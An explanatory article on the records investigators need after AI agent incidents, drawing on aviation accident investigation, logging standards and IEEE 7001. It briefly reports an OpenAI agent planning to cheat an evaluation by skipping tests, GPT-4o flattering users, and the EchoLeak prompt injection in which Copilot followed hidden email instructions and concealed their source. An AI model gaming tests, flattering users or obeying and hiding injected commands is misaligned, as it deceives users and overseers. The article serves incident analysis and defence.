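# What Accident Investigators Need from an AI System: Records, Replay and Reconstruction

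## What is an accident investigation, and what is there to investigate in an AI system?

An accident investigation examines one past event that did harm, or came close to it, to prevent a repeat. The investigator, who may work for a public board, an outside institute or the company that built the machine, asks what happened, why, and what would stop it from happening again. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates all civil aviation accidents in the country, divides its work the same way. According to its *Aviation Investigation Classification*, the board establishes the facts and circumstances, determines one or more probable causes, and issues safety recommendations. AI systems now send emails, change files and move money, and when one does damage, somebody has to answer the same questions about software.

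Knowing what happened in an accident may not explain why it happened. In 2006 Comair Flight 5191 crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, which was too short for the aircraft. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture notes on a method of accident analysis, traces the causes beyond the cockpit. The crew's airport chart did not match the taxi route, which construction work had changed. Lexington had faxed the airline a local notice to pilots, but the airline left it out of the crew's flight papers. A single controller was working both tower and radar, and cleared the flight for take-off while it stood at the wrong runway. The airport had passed its last three federal inspections. An inquiry that stopped at "pilot error" would have left these conditions in place for the next crew. The MIT notes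 call this mistake "root cause seduction", in which belief in a single root cause gives an illusion of control and the same accident keeps happening.

### Debugging, criminal inquiries and lawsuits

A programmer who is debugging software wants it to work and can stop when the fault no longer appears. An accident investigator has to explain the particular run that did the damage, including what happened outside the program, such as who gave it permission to act and why nobody checked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case where this difference matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chat models, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about the cause, which was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the flattery. Withdrawing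 such an update removes the behavior, but developers still don't know which combination of changes to avoid.

A criminal inquiry looks for a person who broke the law, and it can run alongside an accident investigation. After Pan Am Flight 103 was destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch wrote the accident report while Scottish police and the FBI pursued the criminal case, according to *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* in the aviation magazine Airways.

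The sole objective of an aircraft accident investigation is prevention under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Any proceedings about blame must be separate, under provisions that ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) restates. In the US, the federal rule in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* describes investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". A liability suit, by contrast, settles who pays, and each side brings the evidence that helps it. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accidents they cover, according to *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)* in the aviation safety encyclopaedia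 SKYbrary.

The separation matters in practice because people who expect a lawsuit have good reason to say and write little. Ezell and colleagues see this problem in AI, where companies don't know what liability they take on when they document an incident and share their findings, which can discourage full reporting.

### What counts as an incident

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They count four kinds of harm:

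- injury or other harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

The definition covers misuse as well as malfunction, so an event is still an AI incident if a criminal tricked the system into it. It also covers harm that arises between two or more AI systems when none has malfunctioned. An AI incident is "serious" if someone dies or the harm is serious in one of the other ways. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious to qualify.

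In the same vocabulary, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The term covers both near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not, and risks in a system's design or training before anything has gone wrong. "Near miss" is the more useful term for an investigator, who needs an actual event to reconstruct.

Real incidents can begin with ordinary requests. Ezell and colleagues mention one from 2024 in which a user gave an AI system remote access to a computer. The system made unintended changes, and the computer stopped working.

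### How an AI agent works

The system in that case was an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a payment service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Agents are harder to investigate than chatbots because more happens between the request and the outcome.

In a fictional example, a company uses an AI purchasing agent to pay its suppliers. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice. The agent reads an email from the supplier, calls the payment service and sends 48,000 euros to the wrong account. The employee sees only a one-line confirmation that the invoice has been paid. Three weeks later, the supplier asks where the money is.

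At the centre of the purchasing agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. It has no hands of its own. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's guide to its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." Everything else is the work of the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The two take turns in a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is the exact text and data that the model receives at that step. The context usually opens with a system prompt: standing instructions that come from the developer, or from the deployer (the company that puts the system to use), and that precede the user's input. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the employee's request and a history of the task so far. When the history grows too long, the scaffold may shorten or summarise it.
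2. The model samples its output token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens.) Because of the draw, the same context can produce a different output another time. Many models first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. The output then ends in a reply to the user or in a request for a tool, with the tool's name and its arguments. For a payment, the arguments would include an amount and an account number.
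3. The scaffold reads the request and executes the tool call. This is the moment at which the money moves. If the scaffold has a check, for instance a limit on the size of payments, the check normally runs here.
4. The result goes back into the context. The scaffold sends the model a new request that contains the earlier messages, the model's last output and the tool's result, and the loop continues until the model replies without asking for another tool.

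The fictional agent would go through this loop at least twice before replying, once to fetch the email and once to pay. By the second pass, the supplier's email is in the same context as the company's instructions, and the model receives both as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a document an agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

Part of the loop may also run on another company's computers. Anthropic itself runs some of its tools, such as web search, and a single request from the customer's application can trigger several searches before it gets a response. The customer still receives a list of the calls and their results, but an investigator may have to ask two companies for the records of one task.

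### Which steps leave a record

No step in the loop leaves a lasting record unless someone arranges for one. Even software that traces an agent's every action may not keep the trace. The tracing tool in Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* collects a timeline of model calls, data operations and errors, and holds it in memory for one request. It sends the timeline to the user's screen and stores nothing on the server.

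Companies that do keep logs often rely on standard logging software, whose default settings differ on whether to record the text that goes into and comes out of a model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for how programs should report their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (a span is the record of one operation) says that logging software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in. This default is reasonable because the texts are large, cost money to store, and may be private or subject to regulation. For agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording the model's name, the temperature and the number of tokens, while the system prompt and messages are opt-in. By contrast, Sentry, a company that sells error-tracking software, says in its *Data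 Privacy* documentation that its agent integrations also collect the contents unless the customer turns this off.

| Step | OpenTelemetry's default | Sentry's default |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold assembles the context | Number of input tokens, no text | System prompt and other input text |
| Model samples its output | Model name, temperature, number of output tokens, no text | Model name, token count and text of the response |
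| Scaffold executes a tool call | Name of the tool, no arguments | Name of the tool and its arguments |
| Result returns to the context | No contents | Contents of the result |

In the fictional payment example, OpenTelemetry's default settings would record that a payment tool ran and when, but not the account number or any of the email's text.

Model developers also offer logging, with conditions. OpenAI's *Tracing*, part of the manual for its agent-building software, says that the software records model outputs and tool calls by default, but that tracing is unavailable to organisations whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain their data. For agents that run on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI builds the trace only after a turn ends, and customers can export it only if their organisation has that feature enabled. Whether a company can reconstruct a bad payment therefore depends on settings that an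 engineer probably chose for cost or privacy reasons, before anyone thought about accidents.

Even detailed logs usually leave some things out. The probabilities of tokens the model did not sample are lost unless the developer requested them. Anything the scaffold cut to shorten the context is also lost if the log holds only the shortened version.

The reasoning trace is a special case because the deployer may never have had it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, it decided not to show users the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes and criticises OpenAI's statement of that decision. The model may also continue a task without the text in which it worked out the previous step. In the multi-step conversation that OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives as an example, inputs and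 outputs carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning does not.

### What an investigator would ask for

The employee in the fictional case has one line of text. Ezell and colleagues list the information that would help to explain such an event, under the headings of activity logs (records of everything that went into and came out of the model and the scaffold), system documentation and access, and information about tools. Applied to the lost 48,000 euros, their list becomes something like this:

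- the context at every step, with the system prompt, the employee's request and the email exactly as the model received it, including any text that a person reading the email would not have seen;
- the model's outputs at every step, with the reasoning trace if anyone has it;
- each tool call with its arguments and result, above all the account number in the payment request;
- the scaffold's own logs, which would show whether a filter or a payment check ran and what came of it;
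- the exact versions of the model and the scaffold, settings such as the temperature, and a list of recent changes;
- the state of the tools before and after the payment, and the credentials that let the agent pay at all;
- access to the same system, so that the investigator can run the case again.

The list is long because many different events could have produced the one line on the screen. A fraudster may have written in the supplier's name to announce new bank details, and the system prompt may have had no rule for that. The email may have contained a prompt injection. It may have been genuine, but the scaffold cut off the line with the account number when it shortened the text. Or the email may have quoted two account numbers, and the model copied the old one. Ezell and colleagues would sort these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. By cognitive errors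 they mean observable flaws in how the agent handled its task, without claiming that it has a humanlike mind. The remedies have little in common. A rule about changed bank details would not fix a scaffold that truncates emails, and the company could not work out which of the two problems to fix from a log that holds only the name of the payment tool.

The reasoning trace seems the obvious place to start, and it is sometimes enough to explain what happened. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In the fictional case, a trace containing "the supplier has changed its bank details" would be a good lead, but the investigator would still have to check it against the email.

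A real case from 2025 resembles the fictional one. Researchers found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse it from the published advisories. These describe what happened but leave out the logs, the reasoning traces and the details of Copilot's defences. Without that information, they could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

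## How do investigators' needs differ from those of users and auditors?

A user of an AI system mostly wants to know what to do next. An auditor, who checks whether a system or organisation meets a stated standard, wants to know how it performs across many cases. An investigator wants to know why one event happened, and can't switch to a better-documented event if the records are poor. Most of the differences in this table follow from the investigator's need to explain that particular event.

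| | User | Auditor | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of interest | My next decision | The population of cases, or the organisation behind them | One past event |
| Time | Now and the next use | A review period | The run-up to the event, with the versions in use then |
| Level of detail | A few sentences | Documents, test results, statistics and samples | Every step, with exact text and values |
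| Form | An explanation | Evidence of conformity | The raw record |
| Sensitive data | Little beyond the user's own | Redacted samples often suffice | Often the very text that redaction removes |
| Running the system again | Rarely | Planned tests, usually on the current version | The same episode on the version involved |

In the fictional case of the lost 48,000 euros, the employee wants to know whether the supplier has the money and whether to trust the purchasing agent with the next invoice. An auditor might ask how many of the year's payments went to unverified accounts, and whether the company has a rule about such payments. If the answer is four in ten thousand, the company may well pass the audit, but nobody will have learned what happened to this payment.

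Questions about many runs also need different data from questions about a single run. A company that runs agents may want to know how often they change their plan after the first step, an example from *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). To count that, it needs the same fields filled in for thousands of runs, and traces of individual runs are hard to count from. An investigator needs details of a single run, such as a supplier's email, which a table of counts doesn't contain.

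Time matters more to investigators than to users or auditors because the evidence can vanish. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to the harmful state. An attacker's text may be in the context only before or during the run, so someone who examines the agent a week later could find nothing wrong with it. The paper therefore recommends that companies save in full any memory the agent can overwrite.

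These needs conflict most over sensitive data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and having developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. An auditor counting unverified accounts loses little if the emails are redacted. But if one of those emails carried a prompt injection, an investigator needs to read it despite its private contents, because it is the main piece of evidence.

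Investigators also need some of the documents that auditors read. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies preserve the organisational context of an incident, such as design changes after deployment, documented safeguards and the process for approving them. In the payment case, these records could show who let the agent pay such sums without a second signature.

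### When a good explanation misleads

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The passenger may only need to know that the car swerved to save a life. A developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs. A court wants to know the rules behind the decision so it can settle who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin and colleagues argue that an explanation made for one of them is useless to the others.

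An explanation meant for a passenger can mislead an investigator. "The car swerved to avoid a pedestrian" fits both a case where somebody stepped into the road and one where the software mistook a shadow for a person. The explanation relies on the car's perception, which may have failed.

An explanation can help an investigator but be useless to the person affected. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. Gilpin and colleagues point out that on a cancer scan, the map may highlight the hospital's name, which would mean that the model bases its diagnosis on where the scan was taken. This wouldn't help a patient choose a treatment, but an investigator looking into a missed cancer would want to know it immediately.

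Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found in 1978 that people will accept a reason with no information in it, as long as it has the grammatical form of a reason. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, warn that an invented explanation can be worse than none. They put more trust in explanations that software derives from the decision-making component itself, or from a log of what it did. If a separate model writes the explanations, they suggest changing the stated reason in a hypothetical case to test whether the behaviour changes too.

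An attacker can also tamper with what the user sees. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that, in the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's Copilot hid the source of the instructions it had followed, so the user couldn't trace what had happened. Asking Copilot to explain its actions would therefore have been a poor way to investigate.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

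IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, has built these differences into a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which IEEE has since published as IEEE 7001-2021. It names five stakeholder groups:

- end users;
- the wider public and bystanders;
- safety certifiers, who are the closest to auditors;
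- incident and accident investigators;
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). The scales for users and investigators look like this:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recorder that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
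| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

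These versions, from Winfield and colleagues, are abridged and written only for robots. The standard itself also covers software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. The abridged table leaves level 5 for users undefined. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the standard requires continuous explanation at that level, adapted to the user's needs and context.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a level 4 system must also do everything in levels 1 to 3, but a designer can pick freely among the users' levels. Certifiers start with documents that show how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may get the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests.

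The groups are independent, and a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for any one of them. A product could therefore comply by having a good manual, yet record nothing for an investigator. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the label could mislead, and say that a maker should state the level for each group instead of calling a product "compliant".

How high a system should score depends on what it does. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional hospital cleaning robot and choose level 3 for investigators. They don't think it needs levels 4 and 5, since it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, an AI agent with a shell and a browser should meet both of those levels, because it can do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard.

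Level 4 is the hardest to apply to a language model. A robot that follows programmed rules can log which rule applied. A language model's nearest equivalent is the reasoning trace, which doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so a developer could log every trace and claim level 4 without giving investigators the real reasons. The group that drafted the standard debated whether a system should put its own record into context at all, because the result is the system's interpretation of events and may add bias or errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

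The abridged table also omits a record of the software version and any means of running the system again, both of which Ezell and colleagues want for agents.

### A staged accident with a recorder

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group in Bristol tested a robot's data recorder in a mock accident investigation in February 2024. Volunteers acted out a scene in a warehouse. Two investigators who had not seen it or been told the plot arrived afterwards to work out what had happened.

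"Paul" is lifting boxes in a powered exoskeleton that strengthens his arms. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the machine's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. Soon afterwards a colleague finds him unconscious on the floor after a box hit him in the face.

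The exoskeleton's recorder, a version of the group's "ethical black box" for robots, stored 12 values a second. Six concerned the muscle sensors on Paul's arms and the signals that drive the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a minor fault on the day, the recorder captured nothing from the muscle sensors.

The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then read the log, but they couldn't settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggests he hadn't, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in that conclusion. Paul's own accident was easier to explain. All the logged values had dropped to zero when he fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, since the organisers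 had disconnected it on purpose.

Even the row of zeros that pointed to a power loss could instead have meant that the recorder had failed. Someone in the debriefing suggested adding a "heartbeat" to the log, a regular entry that shows only that the robot is switched on and working. In the script, at least, other evidence agreed with the log. Paul remembers the suit not responding as usual, and the paramedic can't move his arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff.

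The investigators found the data hard to read and asked for a tool to plot or replay it, which is level 5 of the IEEE scale. They also disliked having read the log after the interviews, because they thought reading it first would have let them ask more precise questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first too, because a log is persuasive but incomplete.

An auditor could have visited this warehouse and found its rules in order. Its safety protocol required a supervisor to be present, but Paul broke it. The investigators' recommendations went beyond the rules and included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

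One staged case with two investigators can't show how much a recorder helps in general. No second team worked without the log, or with the full set of sensors, for comparison. The confidence ratings are the two investigators' own judgements, and another pair might have disagreed. The investigators finished in a day, while a real inquiry takes weeks or months and would normally include an exoskeleton expert. The witnesses had no job or lawsuit at stake, and the manufacturer helped to plan the event. A power cut is also a much simpler cause than most of the ways an AI agent can go wrong.

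### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups, then ask which records would reveal each cause.

**System factors** are built into the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, people's feedback on the model's answers, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.

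**Contextual factors** are specific to the task: how the user defined it, which tools the agent had, and what information the agent received. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up customers' orders. When the order database rejects a request because it has received too many, the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only a bad answer, and explaining it requires the tool's error message.

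**Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent carries out the task, at one of four stages. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add the payment service Stripe to a website:

- observation: the agent overlooks a connection that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate;
- understanding: it misses what a subscription involves, and writes no code for recurring bills;
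- decision-making: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe offers a safer one;
- action execution: it writes the code without proper error handling.

The next table condenses their much longer list of which records help with which causes.

| | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt, scaffold logs, reasoning traces, outputs, time stamps | User's prompt, outside information, reasoning traces, outputs, time stamps | Reasoning traces, outputs, time stamps |
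| System documentation and access | Documents, change logs, code, settings, access to the model | Settings, access to the model | Settings, access to the model |
| Tool information | None | Versions, functions, permissions, stored data, state, errors | None |

The documents and change logs that auditors usually rely on help only with system factors. To find a cognitive error, an investigator needs the record of the run itself or access to the model. The table is best read as a guide to where to look first, because the columns depend on each other. For example, an investigator can't establish that an agent misread an email without having the email, which the table lists only under contextual factors.

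One event can also have causes in more than one group. If a web page with hidden commands makes an agent send out private data, the page is a contextual factor and the weak filter that let it through is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues accept this overlap because each description suggests a different repair, in this case blocking the page and improving the filter.

### A certified product with an unexplained flaw

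EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, shows how much an investigator can learn from public information. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, which makes it a near miss. The researchers who discovered it, at the company Aim Security, had spent about three months working out from the outside how Copilot functions. They reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had a complete patch five months after the report.

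INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Its whole description is one sentence, which says that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

Ezell and colleagues could fill in only part of their framework from public sources. On system factors, they could tell that the scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving, but they couldn't tell why because the scaffold's design isn't public. On contextual factors, they knew that an email had set off the attack, but not which kinds of email would work. They couldn't identify the cognitive error either. They would also need the patch's change log to judge whether the patch was adequate and how much risk remains.

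Most users only want to know whether they need to do anything, and Microsoft told Goldman that they didn't. Microsoft's 2026 advisory on another Copilot flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, is also written for these users. It again describes the flaw in one sentence, and says that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and users don't need to do anything.

Copilot passed an audit while Microsoft was still working on EchoLeak. On 25 March 2025, Bell (2025) announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* that an independent body had certified Copilot under the international standard for AI management systems. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that auditors renewed the certificate in 2026 and recorded no non-conformities or suggestions for improvement.

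The auditors were not necessarily careless. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages AI, in areas such as governance, risk assessment, human oversight and suppliers, and a company can have a sound procedure for security flaws while it is still dealing with one. Similarly, the airport at Lexington had passed three federal inspections before the Comair crash. But a customer can't learn from the certificate why Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email.

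### Do auditors with deep access need the same data?

This comparison may be unfair to auditors, because it sets a thorough investigator against an auditor who only reads documents. Some auditors ask for much more. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that screens about 4.2 million payments a day for fraud. Its compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs and the ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocked payment. An investigator would ask for nearly the same things. Ezell and colleagues take their proposals for investigators' access to models from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues on AI audits.

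The objection is convincing for the fraud system. Its model is a set of 250 decision trees that scores each payment on 87 inputs. If the company stores those inputs and the version of the model, an auditor or an investigator can recompute the score months later.

An agent's run is harder to store because it depends on things outside the model that change during the run. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including details such as the contents of a shopping basket. An auditor can test a shopping agent with a new basket, but an investigator who wants to find out why the agent bought the wrong thing last Tuesday needs the basket from that day, along with the model and scaffold that were running then.

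Missing data also affects auditors and investigators differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings for audits, the lowest of which is for inadequate access. An auditor who gets too little data can give that rating, which is useful to the client. The investigators in Bristol could report only low confidence about the scuffle and did not resolve whether Paul pushed Mike.

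The objection is right that one set of logs can serve both auditors and investigators, and a company that prepares for deep audits will already hold much of what an investigator needs. But the company may keep too little for an investigator if it plans only for the auditor. Suppose it saves complete logs for a random one in every hundred runs. With enough runs, an auditor can estimate the error rate quite well from that sample, but there is only a one per cent chance that the sample includes the payment of 48,000 euros.

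## What have transport safety boards learned to demand?

The first national agency for air accident investigation dates from 1915 (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*), so aviation has had a long time to learn which records its investigators need. Safety boards now have legal powers and recording equipment that investigators of AI systems mostly lack. They got some of these only after earlier investigations had failed because there was too little evidence.

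### Independence from the regulator

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate or delegate the investigation to another country. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IATA, the airlines' trade association, and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The country where the aircraft is registered and the home countries of its operator, designer and manufacturer can each send a representative. If an accident attracts wide public attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days. For any accident it investigates, it should publish the final report within 12 months where possible. If the report is late, the authority must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.

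Independence from the regulator matters because the regulator's own work may be among the causes of an accident. After the Comair crash, for instance, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would have been badly placed to ask what its inspectors had missed when they passed the airport. The NTSB is a separate agency with five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They vote on the probable cause of an accident, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024). The FAA helps to gather facts in every aviation investigation but has no part in that decision.

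In March 2026 ICAO announced changes to Annex 13 because some countries had stopped investigations or passed them entirely to other organisations, so the final report came late or never. The concern arose from recent accidents that may have been deliberate attacks. The changes make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest could let another country investigate, or invite observers. The changes apply from 23 November 2028.

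### Control of the evidence

After an accident in the US, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all records about the aircraft and its crew until the board takes custody. It must also keep its internal memos about the accident. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.

The rules of the NTSB (2022) let its investigators enter property, copy records, take evidence away and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce. Unless the authorities suspect a crime, its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies. The NTSB also has sole authority to decide when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. This matters because a test can destroy the part being examined, so the first test may limit what others can learn from it.

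Trade secrets don't exempt a company from these demands. The NTSB may even publish confidential commercial details if it needs them to support a key finding, provided it gives the company at least ten days' notice.

### The manufacturer as a party

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other modes of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't employ an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it names outside organisations, such as the manufacturer or the airline, as parties to the investigation. Their engineers work under the direction of NTSB staff.

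Each representative signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which commits the company to strict conditions:

- It may not withhold any relevant information from the investigation.
- It may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
- It may not comment publicly on the possible cause until the board has adopted its final report.

A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must also give the NTSB its findings. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in the investigation.

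Parties take part only in establishing the facts. They check the factual reports, which then go into a public docket, an online file that anyone can read. NTSB staff write the analysis without them. Parties may submit their own view of the cause, which also goes into the docket. The board debates the final report at a public meeting where the parties can't speak.

Manufacturers have a good reason to accept these terms, because they learn the facts early and can start repairs before the report is out. But they may also want to protect themselves. Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial* points out that the parties are very often potential defendants. Kreindler is a law firm that represents crash victims, so it has an interest of its own, but the problem is real. The ban on withholding information helps only if somebody would notice a breach,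 and an NTSB investigator may not know to ask for design documents that a manufacturer's engineer knows exist.

### Recommendations and what becomes of them

Recipients can decline an NTSB recommendation, so the board keeps each one open until it has judged the response, and publishes the results. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes the 2022 crash of a de Havilland Otter seaplane that killed all ten people aboard. A small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control. The manufacturer has since changed the maintenance manual for every Otter to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the mechanism apart. In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations to the company as satisfactorily carried out.

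Other recommendations take much longer. In 2001 an American Airlines jet lost its tail over New York after the pilot swung the rudder rapidly from side to side, and 265 people died. The NTSB recommended a change to the design standards in 2004, and the FAA published the new rule in November 2022.

### What flight recorders capture

Airliners carry two kinds of recorder. One, the flight data recorder, stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. On a modern aircraft it can store thousands of different measurements. It typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours of data and overwrites anything older. The memory sits in an armoured case built to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

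Early recorders stored very little, so investigators could not explain some accidents. In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs. Its recorder had stored five measurements, none of which concerned the rudder, and the NTSB closed the case the following year without finding a cause. A USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh in 1994, and its recorder did not store the rudder's position either. The NTSB needed more than four years to conclude that a valve had probably jammed and made the rudder move the opposite way to the pilots' command. In 1997 the FAA raised the number of required measurements to as many as 88 on new airliners, including the positions of both the pilots' controls and the surfaces they move.

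Investigators need records of both the pedal's position, which shows what the pilot asked for, and the rudder's position, which shows what the aircraft did. An AI agent's log similarly needs both the tool call as the model requested it and the action the tool carried out. With only one of these records, the company in the fictional payment case couldn't tell whether the model chose the wrong account or the payment service changed it.

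The cockpit voice recorder captures speech, radio calls, clicks, alarms and engine noise, from which investigators can work out such things as engine speed. The first ones, in 1966, held 30 minutes. Later models held two hours on a continuous loop. A violent crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recording and preserves the last two hours. But after a near miss the aircraft keeps its power and often flies on, so the recorder overwrites the evidence.

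In a near miss at San Francisco in July 2017, an Air Canada jet due to land on a runway lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. It descended to about 100 feet and passed over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB still found several serious safety problems, but had no direct evidence of what the crew saw or how they made their decisions. Aviation authorities treat an event like this almost as seriously as a crash. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) says that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

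In 2018 the NTSB recommended cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio, listing 14 events since 2003 in which the audio had been overwritten. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires the longer recording for new aircraft and estimates the extra cost at no more than about 5,200 dollars per recorder. ICAO had adopted the same standard for large new airliners ten years earlier. A 2024 law requires existing US airliners to have the longer recording by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

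A recording has to be kept for at least as long as people take to notice that something went wrong. In aviation, 25 hours will usually be enough. In the fictional payment case, the supplier asked about the money after three weeks, so the records would have to be kept for at least that long.

### Why the law protects cockpit recordings

Of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal for 25 hours of cockpit audio, 37 raised privacy concerns. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, disciplinary action and prosecution. Some warned that crews would censor themselves when safety depends on their speaking freely. The FAA replied that its own rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. It conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets the recorder back.

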